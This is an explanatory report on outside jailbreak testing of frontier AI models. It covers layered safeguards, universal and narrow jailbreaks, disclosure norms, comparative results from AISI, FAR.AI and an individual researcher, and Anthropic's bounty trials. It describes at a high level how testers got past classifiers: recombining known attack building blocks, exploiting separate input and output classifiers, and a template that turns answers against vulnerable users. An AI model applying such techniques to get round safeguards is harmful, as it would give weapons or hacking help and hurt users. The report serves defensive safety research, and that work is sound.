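# Independent jailbreakers and frontier AI safety: what they find, what deters them, and how labs should work with them

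## What is a jailbreak, and who looks for them?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help its developer wants it to refuse. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The misuse they worry about most involves cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Much of the same knowledge is useful to network defenders and medical researchers, so a lab cannot have its model refuse everything on these subjects. The model has to answer some requests and refuse others, and jailbreakers look for ways to get the refused ones answered.

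Labs attack their own models to find failures before an adversary does, which is called red-teaming. People outside the labs do the same, some under contract and some on their own initiative. What they look for, and whether the lab learns what they find, depends a good deal on who pays them, what legal risk they face and who gets the credit.

### The layers of a guarded model

Labs use several safeguards together because none is reliable alone. The first is training the model to decline dangerous requests, including disguised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had its attacking programs write the prompts to beat older models.

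Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests to the model or its answers and block those they judge dangerous. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not making the chemicals on the strictest list of the chemical weapons treaty. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. More recent systems work in two stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a light probe scans the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, an older, weaker model then answers instead.

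Account checks apply to individual users. When an account trips its monitors often enough, OpenAI can make the model refuse more, or suspend or ban the user. It also relaxes the rules for people it has vetted. Defenders often write a demonstration exploit to find out whether a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under the ordinary rules and 92% with the access OpenAI gives verified defenders.

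Finally, labs search stored conversations for misuse that the live checks missed. Partly for this reason, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data with Claude Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* of June 2026.

A harmless example shows how the layers work together. Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant that must never reveal the murderer in a detective novel. The assistant refuses to answer a direct question, but when a customer asks for a reading-group quiz with an answer key, it includes the murderer's name in the key. The customer has now got past the assistant's training. A classifier that checks each answer for murderers' names might still block the reply before the customer sees it. If the classifier misses it, the shop's records will show that one account requested quizzes on sixty novels in an afternoon. Staff can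 then close the account, but the customer will already have learned who the murderer is in some of the novels.

When someone claims to have jailbroken a model, it therefore matters which layers were running. OpenAI measured the 91.5% on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

If the quiz trick works on only one novel, it is a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one or a few specific behaviours. If it works on every novel in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak, a single reusable technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) testing, Davies likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model.

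Labs worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. When planning for biological and chemical misuse, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards.

The boundary between the two depends on the definition, however. OpenAI calls a jailbreak universal if it can succeed across many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares several companies' models, counts a technique as universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. A technique that works well on cyber requests and fails on everything else could meet the second definition and arguably not the first, so two testers can disagree in good faith about whether a model has a universal jailbreak.

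Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, which leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is minor if it gets past the classifier but stays inside that margin. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 as minor, including the one that had led the US government to restrict access to the model. Because Anthropic decides how wide the margin is, it also strongly influences which jailbreaks count as minor.

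### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Most rules for reporting flaws come from software security, and it is not obvious how well they carry over to AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, leaves open whether AI vulnerabilities differ enough from ordinary software flaws to need their own policies. Anthropic sees a difference of degree, in that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

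A typical software bug recurs whenever a tester repeats the same steps under the same conditions, but a jailbreak works only some of the time. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a technique may fail nine times and work on the tenth. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A technique that works one time in twenty has about a 92% chance of working at least once in fifty attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, and account checks may stop an attacker well before the fiftieth, but a low success rate still offers little protection. For the same reason, a single refusal when a lab tests a reported jailbreak is only weak evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work.

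Testers have adapted their measurements to this. In one evaluation, OpenAI gives the attacker a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. AISI's team has measured how long it takes to break a model, which Davies admits is a rough metric. That time rose from about ten minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart, but the team had still broken every model it had tried.

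Fixes also differ, because a software patch usually closes a hole without taking anything away from honest users, whereas a stricter classifier will often block some of their requests. After the June report on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more innocent requests in routine coding and debugging. The biosecurity group SecureBio measured a similar tradeoff in OpenAI's models. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Labs can reduce this overblocking with more work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to let benign uses through.

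A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and telling only one company leaves the customers of the others exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the secrecy terms of current reward programmes do not clearly permit a researcher to warn the others. AI companies can draw on the experience of software security, which has the same problem when many products share a faulty component.

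The hardest models to protect are those with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring normally run on the developer's servers, so someone with a private copy can avoid them, and can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Davies reports much less progress in protecting open-weight models. Because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies, a jailbreak report can improve the next release but not the current one. OpenAI therefore retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss for harmful purposes before releasing it, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve.

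### Who does the testing

Testers differ in how much they can see and in how free they are to talk about it.

| Tester | What they can see | Where the money comes from | Who can keep findings private |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The model, its written-out reasoning and the safeguard rules | The lab | The lab, as employer |
| Paid contractor | A test version, often with feedback on which safeguard blocked a request | The lab | The lab, by contract |
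| Government institute | Unreleased models and safeguards, where the lab grants access | Taxpayers | The government, and the lab where access came with conditions |
| Non-profit evaluator or academic | Anything from the public product to a model without safeguards | Grants, sometimes the lab | The lab, if they accepted private access |
| Invited bounty hunter | Whatever the reward programme covers | The lab, for findings that qualify | The lab, usually through a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
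| Unaffiliated tester | The public product's answers and refusals | Nobody | Nobody by contract, though the lab can close the account |

In-house teams can see more of a system than outsiders can. OpenAI's red-teamers could read the company's internal safeguard policies and Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. One measured part of their automated searches took an estimated 200,000 hours on high-end chips, which few outsiders could afford. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems, while outside assessors bring independent methods, specialised expertise and fresh perspectives. A team that works from the company's own policies may well share the company's assumptions about where trouble will come from.

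Contractors see less, but still more than the public. Four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra through an interface that showed them how different stages of the safeguards had responded. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired firms including Trajectory Labs, which spent roughly 74 hours on the work and sent over 6,500 requests. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic, the client, made the final judgment on these findings, and after reviewing the transcripts it concluded that all 11 rested on requests its policy permits.

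The main government testers are AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. They do not depend on labs for their budgets, and their work need not be tied to model launches. AISI, for example, red-teams OpenAI's biological safeguards on an ongoing basis. However, they rely on labs for early access, which Anthropic listed among its commitments to the US government in June 2026.

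Non-profit evaluators and academics usually have to give up some control over what they publish to get more access to a model than the public has. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms for outside assessors. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. The assessors sign NDAs, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One sample contract treats everything that an unreleased model produces as confidential. Another exempts non-commercial research on versions that the public can already use, so researchers who use only those versions can publish more freely.

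Bounty hunters are often bound to secrecy without getting a closer look at the systems they test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, for CBRN jailbreaks, both OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to be accepted into their bounty programmes and sign an NDA, and that Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Unaffiliated testers have signed no such agreement, but they break the labs' usage policies when they probe for harmful answers.

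The term "independent jailbreaker" usually refers to anyone who tests a lab's models and is not an employee or contractor of the lab or a government tester. This includes bounty hunters, even those who have signed away the right to publish what they find.

### Where coordinated disclosure came from

Software companies and the people who found flaws in their products fought for years over who should be told first. If finders told only the company, they had no way to make it act. Publishing the flaw could force a fix, but it also revealed the flaw to attackers before users could protect themselves.

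In November 1988, a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the young internet. That year the US government funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now CERT/CC, as an early attempt at a go-between. It takes in reports, works with the affected companies on fixes and publishes advisories. Over the following decades, coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called the embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the embargo lasted a few months under the older norms, and that finders could still privately warn other affected parties during that time.

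Many people called an earlier form of this "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* objects to the word "responsible" as too vague. It also records that the finder might publish when the proposed time ran out if the company did not reply or the two could not agree on a date, which gave the finder some leverage. In the coordinated version, the two sides negotiate the timeline, sometimes through a third party. CERT/CC issued a full guide to the practice in 2017. CyberScoop noted that the Justice Department and a process under the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had already produced their own guidance. The case for listening to outsiders was that vendors, in the words of CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, "have no monopoly on the ability to discover vulnerabilities" in their products.

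Companies began paying for reports of flaws as these norms developed. Netscape offered cash for flaws in a test version of its web browser in 1995, and large technology companies later made such payments routine. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reported flaws that meet its rules. "Disclosure programme" is a broader term for any standing channel for reporting flaws, with or without payment. Neither guarantees coordinated disclosure, because a company can accept a report, and even pay for it, under terms that never let the finder publish.

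AI companies have adopted these practices unevenly. Of the 264 vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 36% had no disclosure channel, and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents.

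## What have outsiders found that labs' own testing missed?

Outsiders have jailbroken several models that their developers had already tested at length. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips to search for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours.

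It is less clear why outsiders succeed. They may simply add to the number of attempts, have ideas that the lab's staff did not, or consider harms the lab never listed. But some of the best outside work comes from people who have a salary and inside information about the safeguards, unlike unpaid jailbreakers with ordinary accounts.

The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its later system card for GPT-6 Astra, the *AI Security Leaderboard*, and tests by Rich Barton-Cooper. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit led by Adam Gleave, produced the leaderboard.

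| Model | Tester | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's own team | Internal | Over 700,000 chip-hours | Best universal jailbreak completed 10% of test tasks, then 0% after fixes |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private firms working with OpenAI | The blocking monitor's reasoning and live classifier feedback | Over a month | Unstated number of findings, all fixed before launch |
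| GPT-5.6 | AISI, a government body | The same, plus the exact wording of the policies | Often hours per jailbreak | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | FAR.AI, which also tests models for labs | Ordinary developer access | 1,500 attacks | No universal jailbreaks |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Ordinary developer access | 1,500 attacks | 448 and 249 universal jailbreaks |
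| 23 models from seven companies | Barton-Cooper, on his own account | Ordinary developer access | 2–3 hours to build, about three days to check | Success rates from 0% to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own team | The model's reasoning and the safeguard policies | At least 200,000 chip-hours | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms working with OpenAI | Feedback on which safeguard blocked a request | Not stated | No jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria |

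### Three sets of testers on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's in-house search used several kinds of automated attack. The 700,000 hours are equivalent to about 80 chips running for a year. OpenAI scored the best universal jailbreak it found by counting how many tasks an attacker could complete with it on CyberGym, a set of software vulnerability exercises. Each task can take hundreds of steps, and the attacker had to get past every safeguard throughout.

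With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so the technique hardly damaged the model's abilities. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, and the attack's success rate fell to zero.

The private firms started on June 3. Unlike real attackers, they could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each request. OpenAI fixed everything the firms reported before launch, but it doesn't say how many findings there were or how many were universal.

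AISI could see the same information about the safeguards, as well as the exact policies they enforce. Some of its jailbreaks remained effective throughout long tasks in which the model works on its own to find vulnerabilities and write exploits, and they did not appear to weaken the model's hacking skills. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

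AISI and the private firms had such similar access that seeing the monitor's reasoning cannot by itself explain why AISI did so well. The policy wording may have helped, or AISI's staff may be unusually good at jailbreaking. The firms may also have found universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI may just not have broken the results down. OpenAI's own team might have found AISI's jailbreaks eventually, since OpenAI gives no dates for AISI's rounds and the in-house search may still have been running.

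The previous model, GPT-5.5, was also vulnerable. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times afterwards, but AISI couldn't check how well the final version worked because the deployed version had a configuration problem.

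### Old techniques in new combinations

FAR.AI's audit in the summer of 2026 tested how well the leading models resist attacks that almost anyone could assemble. The team collected 67 building blocks for these attacks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. It usually adapted them, because companies tend to patch the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak. Even with strict limits on how the blocks could be combined, they yielded over 100 million possible attacks.

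The team tried 1,000 combinations picked at random and 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer. It ran them in three stages to save money:

- Each attack faced eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It went forward in an area if it worked on at least four.
- The survivors faced 24 new requests in that area and had to succeed on half.
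- Those still left faced the full set of 72 requests in the area, where they had to reach the 75% that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak.

On Grok 4.5, made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's passed all three stages in at least one area. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert's did. The expert's pool was only half as large, so the success rates differ even more than the counts. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The attacks share the same 67 building blocks, and many of them probably exploit the same few weaknesses, so they do not represent hundreds of separate flaws.

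The counts are more likely too low than too high. People who checked 600 answers by hand found that the automatic graders had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the safe answers. But the graders checked whether an answer was specific and on topic, not whether it was correct, so the audit doesn't measure how much a working jailbreak would help an attacker.

None of the 1,500 attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. There could still be many undiscovered jailbreaks. By a standard rule of thumb, if 1,000 random tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, 300,000 attacks in a pool of 100 million would work.

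AISI broke both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, each in a matter of hours. FAR.AI wrote all its attacks in advance and never adjusted them to a model's replies, and it deliberately left out methods that search for a weakness by trial and error against a live model. AISI had no such restriction, and it also had inside access. We can't tell much from the two results about whether AISI's freedom to use more methods or its inside access mattered more.

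FAR.AI's independence also needs a qualification, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose that it tests unreleased models for many frontier developers. In 2025 it found critical weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 and worked with both companies on them, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). These are the two companies whose models the audit did not break. Favouritism is an unlikely explanation, since FAR.AI used the same attacks on every company's models, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have had more practice against the kind of attack FAR.AI favours.

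### One template on 23 models

Of the outsiders discussed here, Barton-Cooper is the closest to an independent jailbreaker. He is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and he found his jailbreak by accident. In the summer of 2025 he was building a tool to write realistic examples of AI agents misbehaving, which he needed to train monitors to catch such behaviour. In September he wondered whether a bad actor could repurpose the tool. Within two or three hours he had a reusable jailbreak template that worked reliably on one model, and after about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four frontier models of the time.

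He later ran the template on 23 models with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An answer counted as a success only if an AI grader gave it a perfect score for being specific and useful. He tested most models twice, once with little or no reasoning before the answer and once with a lot.

| Developer | Models | Success with little or no reasoning | Success with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
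| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Three models | 98–99% | 97–99% |
| Google | Seven Gemini models | 16–96% | 3–99% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | Not tested |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Under 1% | 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 23% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| SpaceXAI | Four Grok models | 0–17% | 1–30% |
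| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 13% | 0% |

OpenAI's models were not in the test. A biologist at SecureBio reviewed some answers from Gemini and Grok. The instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the models gave extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous topics.

The results for DeepSeek agree with FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in which one fixed text could be reused across many harmful requests. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro also fit the audit. It answered at most 34% of requests overall, but with little reasoning it answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests, which would clear FAR.AI's 75% bar in that area.

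The two tests gave very different results for Grok 4.5. Barton-Cooper's template drew one harmful answer from it in two full runs, and that answer was cut off midway, while FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the same model. SpaceXAI may have patched the model against this template after Barton-Cooper reported it, but nobody has confirmed this. Either way, a model can resist one well-known jailbreak and still be easy to break with others, so a company that tests mainly against jailbreaks it has heard about will overrate its safeguards.

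Neither test proves that Google or SpaceXAI had missed anything, because their staff may have known about these weaknesses and put off fixing them. Some developers fixed the problem that Barton-Cooper reported, while others later released new models that still had it.

### More attempts, better ideas or other harms?

GPT-5.6 is evidence that outsiders do more than add attempts. OpenAI's search was far larger than anything a small team could do by hand, yet AISI needed only hours to find something OpenAI had missed. If outsiders mainly added attempts, a search that large should have left them little to find.

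A shortage of attempts doesn't explain the weaker models' vulnerabilities either, since any frontier lab could afford the search. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker with its tools would spend about $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, gives $24 for Grok in the cyber area alone, and at least $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the cost of building the tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

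Some models resist jailbreaks better than others mostly because their developers have put more work into defence. Davies supports this with data from a public competition that the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with the security company Gray Swan. More capable models resisted attack only slightly better, and capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. By contrast, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold rise within six months in the expert effort needed to jailbreak a model, from ten minutes to over seven hours. Davies credits targeted work by the companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training.

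The evidence that outsiders bring different ideas is mixed. AISI's speed on GPT-5.6 suggests that its staff tried things OpenAI's programs had not, but neither side has published its methods. FAR.AI's expert did much better than random attacks, but succeeded on the same models and in the same areas. Across the ten model-area pairs for Grok and Gemini, the expert's success rates and the random attacks' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The expert was better at exploiting weaknesses that random search had already exposed, but did not uncover a new kind of weakness.

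Barton-Cooper's jailbreak used no new techniques, as he says himself. But it came out of building training data for safety monitors, which is not where a red-teamer looking for ways to get weapons advice would normally start. A well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny independently arrived at a similar approach, so other people, including lab staff, could presumably have found it too.

The audit and Barton-Cooper's main test add little about harms that labs have not listed, because both covered only weapons and cyberattacks, which labs already worry about most. Anthropic also has classifiers to stop people from using Fable 5 to build rival frontier models, or from copying it by training another model on its answers, but FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper tested for neither.

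Outsiders do better at showing where a lab has defended against one kind of misuse and neglected others. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI had evidently improved its defenses there. In the other four areas, the newer model was at least as easy to break as the old one. Davies describes a model that took AISI about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harmful request. Labs and people on social media are often testing different things, which helps explain why a lab can report excellent results while people post jailbreaks of the same model within days.

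Barton-Cooper did look at one less familiar danger. He altered his template so that a model would answer harmless questions in ways meant to hurt the person asking. Someone could secretly wrap another user's messages in such a template, and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it even when the user seemed vulnerable. Labs test for self-harm and for hidden instructions in material that a model reads, but they may well not have tested for the two combined. This was a single informal test, but it is the best example in these cases of an outsider widening the range of harms under study.

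Outsiders also run the same attacks on competing companies' models. Labs have usually compared each new model with their own previous one, which shows progress but not whether the model is still far behind its rivals. Google's or SpaceXAI's internal results alone could not have shown that two other companies' models withstood the same 1,500 attacks.

### How much is due to access and paid time?

OpenAI says that testers who could see inside GPT-5.6's safeguards could look for weak points far more systematically than ordinary users can. AISI's "hours" are therefore how long it took salaried specialists with this unusual access. Someone working in the evenings with a normal account would probably need much longer, and OpenAI might suspend the account first.

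Testing of GPT-6 Astra showed the same pattern. OpenAI's team, which had the fullest view of the system, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The four private firms saw less of the system and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid and leave the model competent enough to carry out the task. OpenAI says the extra information gave its staff a significant advantage.

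In this case, OpenAI's own staff found what the outside firms missed. Access is a plausible reason, but not the only one. OpenAI has not said how long the firms worked on Astra, or whether its own discoveries met the criteria it applied to the firms'.

Even testers with inside access can miss jailbreaks. After its own staff, AISI, bounty hunters and other outsiders tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic concluded at launch that they were "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Amazon then found the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict access, as the security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) recounts.

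Ordinary access was enough to break the less protected models. Barton-Cooper needed a few days, and FAR.AI used publicly available ideas. For the best-protected models, these cases are much stronger evidence of what paid testers with privileged access can do than of what unaffiliated people can do. So a lab that wants help with its strongest safeguards can't assume that an open invitation to the public will produce results like AISI's.

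### Automated attackers

Labs and outsiders now both automate much of their testing. OpenAI has trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, that improves by practising against other models. When OpenAI described it in August 2026, it was strongest at prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. OpenAI says more efficient attackers of this kind made its tests of Astra more effective for the same amount of computing. The private firms combine human experts with automated methods.

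Outside researchers have similar tools. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get the two models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. The models resisted most attacks. Simply disguising a request almost never worked any more, and most successes came from attackers that adapted to the model's replies.

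This makes FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5 less reassuring, because its audit left out adaptive attacks. However, the automated study covered ten categories of harm, and its attacks may have succeeded mostly in areas that Anthropic guards less closely than weapons and hacking.

Cheap automation probably reduces the value of an outsider who mainly repeats known techniques, because a lab can buy that sort of testing by the hour. Human judgment still made a large difference in FAR.AI's audit, where one expert's choice of building blocks raised the success rate on Grok about twelvefold over random selection. But random selection is a low bar. Comparing experts with a stronger attacker such as GPT-Red, which learns from its failures, would better indicate how long the human advantage will last.

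### Estimating what nobody has found

If two teams test the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second.

Suppose that a lab's own testers find 20 flaws in a model and outsiders find 15, and that five flaws are on both lists. These numbers are invented. The in-house team found five of the outsiders' 15, or one third. If it also found one third of all the flaws that exist, then its 20 findings imply a total of 60:

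20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain unfound. This estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With ten shared flaws, the estimated total would be 30, with only five unfound. With two, it would be 150, with 117 unfound. Even if every assumption holds, five shared flaws are too few for a precise estimate. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 55, with a 95% range from the 30 already found to a little over 80.

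The method also rests on assumptions that jailbreak testing easily breaks:

- **The set of flaws stays the same.** Both teams must test the same version of the model. During the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI was changing the safeguards as reports came in.
- **The teams work independently.** If they share notes or rely on the same published techniques, they will find the same things.
- **Flaws are about equally easy to find.** If some are much easier, both teams will find those, the overlap will be large and the estimate will be too low. The close match between FAR.AI's random and expert attacks suggests that this is a real danger. If the teams specialise in different areas, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.
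- **Everyone agrees on what counts as one flaw.** FAR.AI's 385 successful expert attacks on Grok could be 385 flaws or a handful, depending on how one groups them.

Labs do not publish the data needed to make such an estimate for a real model. OpenAI comes closest, because its cards separate testing by in-house staff, private firms and AISI. Estimating how many flaws remain unfound would also require the number of distinct flaws each group found in the same version of the system, and how many of those another group found independently. OpenAI could release those counts without revealing how any of the jailbreaks work.

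## What does it prove when a bounty finds no universal jailbreak?

Labs announce when a bounty ends without a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that over 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced none. A result like this makes it unlikely that the participants could break the safeguards quickly. It is much weaker evidence about attackers with more skill, better tools or more time.

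Anthropic has run such trials since 2024 on its Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers it trains from written rules. All but the Fable 5 trials tested models and classifiers that Anthropic has since replaced.

| Trial | Effort | Test | Money | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty, 2024 | 183 active people, about 4,720 hours | Ten CBRN questions | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 in all | None |
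| Public challenge, February 2025 | At least 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Eight chemical weapons questions | $55,000 in all | One, and one borderline |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably the May 2025 bounty | 695,000 queries | Eight CBRN questions | Up to $25,000 | Four |
| Redesigned classifier on Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | Eight CBRN questions | Top prize of $25,000 to $35,000 | One |
| Cheaper two-stage version on Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | Eight CBRN questions, four of them new | Up to $35,000 | None in the bounty, some by outside experts |
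| Production version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | Eight CBRN questions | Up to $35,000 | None |
| Fable 5's safeguards adapted to Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Hacking tasks | Not stated | None |
| Fable 5 itself, 2026 | 2,000 submissions | Hacking tasks | Not stated | None |

### The invited bounty and the public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first trial. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants and gave them two months to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers. An automatic grader scored each answer for detail. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions.

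Anthropic accepted none of the first trial's 113 reports as a universal jailbreak, though nine passed on more than six questions. One report seemed to succeed but depended on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic did not count it because it blamed the deployment rather than the classifiers. An attacker would still have had the answers, and Anthropic later said it treats jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that standard, the first trial arguably found one universal jailbreak.

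The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025, the company let the public spend a week attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, probably these more practical ones.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another's jailbreak was borderline universal, because the entrant had to rework it for some questions and feed in parts of one answer. Anthropic had offered $10,000 for the first complete set of answers and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and it decided to pay the other two entrants as well.

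The challenge showed that a determined outsider could find a universal jailbreak for classifiers of this kind, and roughly how long it took. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each successful entrant needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Active participants in the invited bounty had spent about 26 hours each on average, so many of them may have stopped too early. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it could have announced that about 2,600 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak.

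The invited bounty could also have found no universal jailbreak by chance, even if its system was no harder to break than the challenge's. At the challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, a trial of 4,720 hours would find 1.3 on average, and would find none about 28% of the time.

### How the defence changed

In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against CBRN misuse. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited researchers to attack updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until May 18. A few days later, the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that this bounty and other testing had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", all of which Anthropic knew how to fix.

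*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures. It does not name the May bounty, but it describes a system on the same model that had four universal jailbreaks, which their finders said took an average of 27 hours each. Another nine attacks worked on at least six of the eight questions.

This system used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer. Testers found attacks that exploited this separation, since neither classifier saw the whole exchange. Some of the most successful methods in the public challenge had also got around the classifier that read the answers. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the preceding conversation. Testers of the new design found one universal jailbreak after 100 hours of work. The company then reduced the computation the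 system needed by screening in two stages, as it still does.

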